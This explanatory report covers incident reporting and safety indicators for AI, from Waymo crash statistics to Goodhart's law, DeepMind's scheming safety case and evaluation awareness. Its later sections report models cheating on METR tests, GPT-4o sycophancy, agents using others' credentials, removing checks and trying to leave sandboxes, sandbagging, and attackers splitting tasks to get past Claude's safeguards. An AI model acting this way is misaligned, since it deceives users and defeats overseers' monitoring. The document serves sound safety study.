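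Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit such deception, so lawyers could argue about which of the summer's events it covers.

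A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would go further by giving developers seven days to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, whether or not anybody was harmed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A White House task force set up in October has 120 days to make recommendations, and its head has called incident reporting a central priority. The task force told Axios that reporting was already mandatory, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report didn't specify how anyone would check compliance or what the penalties would be.

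Australia's experience shows why a reporting deadline matters. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia, the government's benefits agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The government has since agreed to consider making notification mandatory within fixed periods.

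Reporting deadlines alone won't give AI the kind of incident reporting that aviation has. A developer that fears a fine or a lawsuit can look less hard for incidents, and it can't report those it hasn't found. An AI scheme modeled on aviation's would let developers' engineers send reports to a body that can't punish anyone, and would waive penalties for companies that promptly report harmless breaches. It would still need penalties for a developer that knew about an incident and didn't report it.

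## Can a trend in real-world harm be attributed to one AI system?

Incident reports can show that an AI system was involved in a particular harm, but some safety claims are broader, for example that robotaxis make a city's streets safer or that a chatbot doesn't raise the number of suicides. Checking such a claim requires separately establishing whether the harm rose or fell, whether AI caused the change, and which developer's system contributed to it.

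It can be hard to tell even whether harm rose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents with self-driving cars had risen very slightly over the years, but had fallen slightly when divided by the autonomous miles driven in California. Neither trend was distinguishable from no change, and the incidents came from many places, while the mileage covered only California.

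### The favourable case: robotaxi crashes

Robotaxis are about the easiest AI systems to assess in this way, thanks to their known mileage and human benchmark, and American operators must also report crashes to the federal regulator. The latest result comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
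|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

*Waymo states the reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The counts and intervals are calculated from those figures with the Poisson model, treating the human benchmark as exact.*

The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. To build the benchmark, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. The weighting matters a lot in San Francisco, where the human crash rate in the places Waymo drove after its commercial launch was over 30% higher than in the county as a whole, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety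 Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Comparing rates in different units can reverse the result. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers against the crash rate and a quarter better against the crashed-vehicle rate. The crashed-vehicle rate is the right comparison, because the operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes.

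Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, also ask developers to guard against bias by publishing their mileage by location, announcing their benchmarks before they have driven far, fixing the reporting period before the analysis, and letting outsiders check the work. Otherwise, a company could choose among many cities, crash types and severity levels and publish only the comparisons that favour it.

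A long reporting period hides recent changes, just as an average error rate since release does. About 50 million of the 271 million miles date from the latest three months. If the injury crash rate had doubled in those months, the reduction over the whole period would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. But a shorter period includes fewer crashes, and some single-city results are already almost meaningless because they are based on so few. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which counts as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

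### How well the comparison holds up

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has made a more independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and the mileage data still came from Waymo.

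The two analyses report very different absolute rates. Waymo puts the rate of injury crashes per million miles at 3.77 for human drivers and 0.67 for its own vehicles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.49 and 0.28. The analyses define an injury crash differently, which explains part of the gap, and they also cover different years and areas. But each treats both kinds of driver in roughly the same way, and the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is almost identical (0.18 and 0.19). A threshold for such an indicator should therefore be a ratio to a matched benchmark, because absolute rates vary a lot between analyses.

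Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance data address the point about old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for the newest ones, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can show whether robotaxis improve on current traffic, but not whether they drive as well as a careful person.

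Empty cars also account for some of the reduction in injuries. About half of the crashed Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with occupied cars. This part of the reduction is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving.

The largest gap is that a comparison limited to surface streets misses problems on freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active roadworks. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, similarly complains that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations and play down unusual cases. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) adds that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to assess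 fatal crashes separately.

Crash counts are a poor measure of danger without mileage. Land Line reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026, but Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi service there. Most other companies publish little or no mileage. Researchers sometimes replace missing mileage with a count of crashes that the technology shouldn't affect, such as being hit from behind. But Teoh and colleagues' best estimate is that other drivers rear-end Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-end human drivers. Using those crashes as a measure of distance would therefore shrink Waymo's overall reduction in crashes from 68% to about 47%.

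### Why a chatbot's users are hard to compare with other people

A chatbot's logs don't record what happens to its users afterwards. Hospitals and police record the harm, but seldom record whether the person had used a chatbot. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, but chatbots have no equivalent baseline, because someone who didn't ask a chatbot about their symptoms might have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

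People who use a chatbot for a given purpose also differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a population is in severe distress and has 20 times everyone else's risk of self-harm. Suppose also that 20% of the distressed group talk to a chatbot about their feelings, compared with 9.5% of everyone else, and that the chatbot has no effect on anybody. Its users will still harm themselves about 57% more often than non-users, because a larger share of them were already in distress. Robotaxi researchers can remove much of the corresponding problem by comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets, but adjusting for distress would require knowing who was distressed before they started using the chatbot.

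### How small an effect on the total can be

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to work out how much of a population's harm would disappear without some exposure. If p is the share of people exposed and RR is the relative risk (their risk divided by the risk they would have had without exposure), then:

```
rise in total harm    = p × (RR − 1)
                      = 0.10 × (1.2 − 1)  =  2%

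attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) / (1 + p × (RR − 1))
                      = 0.02 / 1.02       =  1.96%
```

If 10% of people use chatbots in a way that makes some harm 20% more likely for them, the total rises by only 2%. A harm that would have happened 10,000 times a year happens 10,200 times. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the use, and their chatbots are equally risky, they account for 100, 60 and 40 of the additional cases.

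Harm to 200 more people would be serious but hard to detect, because two yearly totals of about 10,000 typically differ by around 140 through random variation alone. Detecting a 2% rise four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 31,000 cases in each year. Detecting the smallest developer's 0.4% would take about 770,000. In practice, the total also changes with the economy, the weather and how hospitals record cases, and more data would not average out these effects.

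Dividing the harm among developers by market share is also only a guess. If the smallest developer's chatbot gave all the dangerous advice, all 200 cases would be due to it. The shares of harm attributable to each chatbot don't have to add up to 100%. If somebody needed help from two chatbots to carry out an attack, removing either one would have prevented it, so the attack is fully attributable to each.

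### Methods that try to isolate the cause

Researchers can estimate one system's effect by comparing places where it was released at different times. Suppose a chatbot launches in region A in March and in region B a year later. Over that year, cases of a harm rise from 5,000 to 5,250 in A and from 5,000 to 5,150 in B. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 100 cases or 2%. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful if the developer launched first where it expected the most demand. People in B may also have used a rival chatbot that year. With counts this small, chance alone would often produce a difference of 100 cases. A developer could remove the bias from launch order by choosing the order at random, but it would still need many more cases and access to records of the harm.

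Outages and bans are natural experiments, meaning events outside the researchers' control that remove the chatbot from some people and not from others. An outage is too short to study most serious harms. In four hours, a harm that occurs 10,000 times a year occurs about five times, and 2% of that is a tenth of a case. A ban lasts longer, but people find ways around it. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. Researchers could therefore measure the ban's immediate effect on work, but it would have been a poor test for a harm that takes months to develop.

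In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have suffered the harm and compare their past chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. This suits rare harms because nobody has to follow millions of users and wait for the harm to occur. In the example above, about 11.8% of the harmed people would be chatbot users, compared with 10% of the others, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 people in each group. Information about chatbot use is also likely to be more complete for the harmed group. After a suicide, relatives or police may search the person's phone and find conversations that nobody would look for on the phone of someone in the comparison group. The method also doesn't by itself account for people who were distressed before they started using a chatbot.

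The most direct method is to match incident reports to the provider's logs. A hospital or the police would give the developer details of a case, and the developer would look for relevant conversations. An account alone means little, because if 10% of people use the chatbot, about 100 of any 1,000 victims will have one by coincidence. A conversation in which the person asked for a lethal dose and the chatbot told them what it was is much stronger evidence. But the person may have used a temporary chat, someone else's account or a model that runs on their own computer, so a failed match doesn't rule out the chatbot's involvement. Sharing medical records with a company also raises privacy problems. The company would be checking its own responsibility, so an independent body with access to both sets of records would be a better judge.

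### One incident and a disputed trend

Logs are most useful when the harm passes through the developer's system. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company had noticed suspicious activity in September, and over the next ten days it identified and banned accounts and warned the targets. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in for only a few important decisions per attack. Anthropic could also see from the logs how the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards, by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm testing its own defences.

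In a case like this, nobody needs a national trend to see that harm occurred or which developer's model was involved. It is still unclear whether the group would have broken in without Claude, perhaps more slowly. Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic's account, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical details they needed to check it. Even a complete log would cover only this group's use of Claude, not other groups' use of another company's model.

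A fall in employment is harder to attribute to one AI system, because nobody records the jobs that employers decide not to offer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. They used payroll records and allowed for changes that affected whole firms. In 2026, some studies attributed young workers' difficulties to AI and others to remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners.

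These explanations are hard to separate because the jobs that chatbots can partly do, such as programming and customer service, are often jobs that people can do from home, so an index of exposure to AI also partly measures remote work. Timing helps a little, since remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but employers may have taken years to react to either. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI and kept people in the office with firms that went remote and adopted little AI. Even if AI turned out to be the cause, the test would not show which developer's model was responsible, because a firm may buy several.

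### What a safety case can claim about harm in the world

For robotaxis, a safety case can claim a lower crash rate than a matched human benchmark, as long as it specifies the streets, the period and the kinds of crash. An indicator can contradict such a claim. A lower crash rate doesn't establish that the vehicle is safe enough, as Teoh and colleagues point out and Waymo agrees. Before releasing a software version, Waymo decides in its safety case whether the version is safe enough, and it later uses the crash data to check how well that process works.

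A chatbot's developer should mostly make claims that its own records could contradict. It could claim, for example, that it investigates every credible report of serious harm within two weeks, and that no more than two of these reports a year turn out to involve material help from the chatbot. It would also need to state how many reports it couldn't match to any log, because otherwise a developer that kept no logs would easily meet the second claim.

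A safety performance indicator can't usefully check a claim that the chatbot doesn't raise the national total of some harm, because the total may rise for other reasons or fall despite the chatbot's contribution. National figures can still prompt an investigation, like the non-indicator data that UL 4600 asks makers to use. If a developer cites a study that found no effect on the total, the safety case should state how large an effect the study could have missed. For a harm with 31,000 cases a year, a study that can only just detect a 2% rise could easily miss several hundred additional victims a year.

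## How do indicators fail when people or models aim at them?

When a developer's own records can contradict its safety claims, the developer and its employees have a reason to want those records to look good. Training that rewards high scores can also push a model toward making them look good. A metric that tracks safety well may stop doing so once somebody tries to improve the number.

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that a regularity in the statistics tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart meant genuine regularities, which depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, one in every 500 missed pedestrians might lead to a collision while engineers ignore the count of misses, but that ratio could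 change once their bonuses depend on the count.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in the same decade. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was police departments that politicians judged by the share of crimes solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. This raised the share of crimes solved but made justice worse. Similarly, a change can improve a safety indicator while making the system more dangerous.

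### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a company tests ten equally safe software versions, each of which misses ten pedestrians on average over a test route. By luck alone, the best of the ten scores will average about 5.5 misses. If the company releases the version with that score and sets its threshold at seven misses, the fleet will cross the threshold even though nothing has got worse. Testing that version again on a new route gives an unbiased estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact metric, but engineers can estimate its size.

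Extremal failure happens when somebody pushes a metric to values where its usual relationship to safety no longer holds. Among ordinary drivers, fewer hard stops probably mean better anticipation. That relationship no longer holds for a car that engineers have tuned to almost never brake hard, because sometimes a hard stop is the only way to avoid hitting a child.

In causal failure, somebody changes the metric in a way that doesn't improve the outcome it is meant to track. A carmaker may estimate missed pedestrians from how often the camera and the radar disagree. If its engineers then train both detectors to agree on the same recordings, disagreements will fall, but the detectors may now miss the same people. This can happen even if the engineers didn't intend to cheat.

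Adversarial failure happens when other people, pursuing their own goals, make an indicator misleading. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward. Similarly, a chatbot developer that pays for each reported jailbreak may receive one jailbreak split into ten reports. Criminals may reword their requests until the classifiers stop flagging them, so the measured rate of misuse falls while the misuse continues.

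### What self-driving companies counted

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement as a case in which the car's technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company decided for itself when safety had required a takeover.

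In 2016 Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times, according to Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The company then simulated what each car would have done alone and reported only the cases where it would have acted unsafely. That left 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles, or 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Bosch reported 1,467 takeovers per 1,000 miles, more than 7,000 times Waymo's rate. Waymo's filter is defensible because it removes takeovers by drivers who were merely being careful, but outsiders had to trust Waymo's simulator.

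Apple changed its rule for counting disengagements partway through a reporting period. Up to June 2018 it counted every takeover and every software disengagement, 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July it counted only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles (Bigelow, 2019, *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California*). The rate fell by a factor of more than 6,000, and better driving can explain very little of that. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives a lower rate for the full count, one disengagement per 1.1 miles, because it divides the old count by the miles from both periods.

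Apple's disengagement rate fell from one per 118 miles in 2019 to one per 145 miles in 2020, based on only 64 and 130 disengagements. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five, but Fortune (2021) took it as a sign of better technology.

Companies also used the figures for publicity. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to 0.09 per 1,000 miles. A company that wants a low rate has a reason to test on easy roads and to discourage its drivers from taking over early, and both would make testing less useful. Cruise, however, told the state that it looked for the hardest situations in San Francisco.

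The state ended the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report crashes, mileage, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic. During testing they also report hard braking, which is defined to include deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared. A company can't reinterpret that number, but it could limit its cars' braking to 4.9. Its reports would then show no hard braking, but a car travelling at 35 mph would need 25 metres to stop, compared with 15 metres at a deceleration of 8.

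Outsiders can distort the new figures too. The California State Assembly notes that activists immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A count of stuck cars would have risen even if the software had no fault.

### A hospital target that seems to have saved lives

In 2004 England began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It later lowered the target to 95%. Managers who missed the target risked losing their jobs, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* reports that critics complained of gaming, cheating and unreliable data.

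Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the effects of the four-hour target from how patients' departures bunched around the four-hour mark. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. The target distorted medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, but mortality fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimated that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone.

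Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits shortened most, not in those with the most additional admissions. This suggests that shorter waits saved the lives, although the researchers cautioned on VoxEU that the comparison isn't causal. However, *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review which found that the target hadn't consistently improved clinical outcomes. The 14% figure also depends on an estimate of how long patients would have waited without the target, which nobody could observe.

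Whatever its average effect, the four-hour target had a weakness. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target has been missed and gives staff no further reason to hurry. These patients badly need faster care. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than 5 million patients that found one extra death for every 82 whose admission took six to eight hours. A second indicator for very long waits would cover these patients.

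### User approval and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began to restore the previous version the next day.

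The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, it also ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage from a small group of users who tried the new version with those for the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

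The A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured approval, which training had just rewarded. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the good results. It has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

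### When the measured model does the gaming

In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

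The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a safety case claimed that the model's horizon was below 50 hours. Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the whole interval is below that threshold, but the other two estimates are above it. The usual rule may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

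A developer should therefore fix the scoring rule before the test and report how much the other rules would change the result. If different rules put the model on different sides of the threshold, the test hasn't supported the claim.

### Matching the remedy to whoever is gaming

A remedy that works on a hospital manager may do nothing about a chatbot.

| Who distorts the number | Example | Remedy |
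|---|---|---|
| Staff | Reviewers who dismiss alerts to clear a backlog | Random audits; don't tie pay to one number |
| The company | Apple's new counting rule | A fixed definition; outside measurement; old data recalculated under any new rule |
| Users and other outsiders | Jailbreak sellers; activists with traffic cones | Secret detection details; an investigation of each cause |
| The model | GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits | Keep the indicator out of training; inspect what the model did |

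GPT-4o also belongs in the last row, even though nobody need have intended to game anything. Training found the easiest way to raise approval.

When two indicators are paired, gaming one shows up in the other. Campbell recounted that Soviet nail factories with a target for weight made large nails, and those with a target for number made small ones. A factory that has to meet both targets can't use either trick. The draft of UL 4600 similarly included both missed objects and ghost objects (false detections), since a detector that reports a pedestrian everywhere never misses one. A chatbot developer could pair a count of harmful answers with a count of refusals of harmless requests. But a company can still get around a pair by redefining both counts.

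Random audits need only a small sample when the error is reasonably common. If 5% of dismissed alerts were real problems, a second reviewer who checks 60 random dismissals has a 95% chance of finding at least one. None of the cases above tested audits, so the argument for them here rests only on this calculation. Audits also can't recover events that nobody recorded.

Some evidence supports outside measurement. Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana where contractors whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers, and an outside evaluator discovered it. The Joint Research Centre, however, holds that government agencies generally shouldn't define a chemical site's indicators, because each site is different. That is a good reason to let operators choose what to measure, but California's experience suggests that someone else should check how they count it.

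An outside evaluator also needs independence and access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Keeping the test questions secret would have stopped the Texarkana contractors from teaching the answers. Secrecy works less well against a capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found ways to get information about hidden tests from inside the test environment. A developer can publish its metric and threshold and keep only the sample secret, so outsiders can still hold it to its promise.

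Keeping an indicator out of training matters most when it detects misbehaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. For the same reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour. Monitors for misbehaviour should therefore have a second threshold, so that a sudden drop in detected misbehaviour also starts a review.

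These precautions have a drawback, because targets make people act. English hospitals probably wouldn't have cut waits as much if managers' jobs hadn't depended on it. Faster emergency care is a reasonable target because it seems to protect patients directly. A chatbot developer could pay its staff for fixing jailbreaks quickly, provided that someone else checks the fixes. It shouldn't pay them for a low number of flagged conversations, because the easiest way to lower that number is to flag less.

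## Which assumptions can no field metric check?

Field metrics cannot check some assumptions, because the field data would look the same whether those assumptions were true or false. Engineers can find them by asking, for each assumption, how the data would differ if it were false. Gaming is a different problem, because a gamed indicator could have shown a claim to be false before it was gamed.

### A test for each assumption

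Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents don't scheme, and its monitoring goes a month without an alarm. If the claim is true, the probability of such a quiet month is 0.99, because the monitoring gives a false alarm one month in 100. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.98, because a scheming agent would almost always wait for a better moment. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

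```
likelihood ratio = P(quiet month if the claim is true)
                   / P(quiet month if the claim is false)
                 = 0.99 / 0.98  =  1.01
```

Someone who was 90% sure of the claim beforehand had odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. The quiet month multiplies those odds by 1.01, giving 9.09 to 1, or 90.1%, so their confidence barely changes. An alarm is twice as probable if the claim is false, so it would halve the original odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

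By contrast, a field metric can check the kind of packet-loss claim UL 4600 deals with. A network that lost one packet in ten would cross the metric's threshold almost at once, so a log with no violations practically rules out that level of loss.

More quiet months help only if each one is a fresh chance for the problem to appear. Even then, raising the 90% to 99% would take nearly 20 years. But scheming would be a hidden property of the model that stays the same from month to month. Suppose that one scheming model in 100 would act within the first month and the other 99 would wait for an opportunity that ordinary work never offers. The first quiet month rules out the kind that would act early. After that, a quiet month is exactly as probable with a scheming model that waits as with an honest model, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.01 however long the developer watches.

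The same reasoning limits how much field data can support any assumption. If half of the ways it could be false would leave the data unchanged, data that show no problem can at most double the odds that it is true. Someone who starts out 90% confident can never get beyond about 95%.

### Six kinds of assumption that fail

All the examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of assumption | Example | What happens if it is false |
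|---|---|---|
| The harm is too rare to show up | The chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack is below 1 in 10,000 a year | Even if the chance is 1 in 100, 99 years in 100 pass without an attack |
| What would have happened without the model | Someone who got dangerous instructions could have found them in a library | The logs contain the same conversation |
| Use outside the developer's view | Nobody has copied the model's weights | The thief runs the copy elsewhere, and the developer's logs don't change |
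| Behaviour that differs when observed | Agents behave as well in unmonitored sessions as in monitored ones | The monitored sessions look just as good |
| Capabilities that nobody has drawn out | The model can't find serious software flaws by itself | Nothing happens until someone finds the right prompt or adds the right tool |
| The reliability of the monitor | The monitor catches 95% of escape attempts | A blind monitor reports no attempts, as a good monitor does when there are none |

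Some of these assumptions are harder to check than others. Field data give claims about what would have happened without the model a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because logs of real use don't record that alternative. The assumption that the weights haven't been stolen is easier to check, since a stolen copy might turn up for sale even if the developer's own data contain no sign of theft. An untapped capability can also appear suddenly, and a single observation of it is then enough to disprove the claim that the model lacks it.

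### The DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that depends heavily on assumptions like these. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not do severe harm by scheming:

```
CLAIM: The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned
|
+-- Causing severe harm would take BOTH top human-level
|   stealth AND basic situational awareness
|     Evidence: research literature; a comparison with how
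|               companies oversee their employees
|
+-- The model lacks AT LEAST ONE of the two
      Evidence: 5 tests of stealth,
                11 tests of situational awareness
```

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, using them, and seeking out more.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink, then looked for defeaters, mapped routes to severe harm and wrote counter-cases. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to balance the developer's bias, so their findings are best read as one side of an argument.

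They weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the idea behind the likelihood ratio. They reported categories instead of numbers because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective. The results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the two abilities in deployment.

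One reason is that nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests require the same insight, that the model can't finish the task without changing a configuration file. A model could also fail the tests because it is bad at using tools. Most of the tests take place in a single session, although a model with a memory could build up awareness over many.

The most important finding for indicators is about how long the case stays valid. DeepMind meant the case to cover immediate successors within four months but did not tie that period to any measurable condition. Meanwhile, developers work to improve models' planning and their ability to infer what people are thinking, because customers want both, but these abilities would also help a model to scheme. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case should explain "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid".

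DeepMind could answer this at least in part. The case could lapse, for example, if an agent inside the company changed the settings of its own monitoring without being asked, or used what it knew about its deployment to get round a restriction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports similar events at OpenAI, whose auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to leave an isolated environment. One such event would be strong evidence against a claim that the model lacks situational awareness, but a year without any would be only weak evidence for it, because a model can have an ability and not use it.

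DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. It had already conceded several of the objections in its original paper, including that a model might deliberately underperform on tests ("sandbagging") and that companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee employees. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, but they judged it by the standard for such a decision. That would be harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research.

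### Models that recognise tests

A model can sandbag only if it can tell that it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has become common. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell test conversations from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of DeepMind's case, was among the lowest at 0.76, still far better than guessing. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect tests.

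Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. That count can fall while awareness rises. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

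Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear, although the model was reacting to fairly obvious cues.

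Whether a model recognises a test matters only if this changes what it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its writer calls very tentative, on two Claude models given a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line cut cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

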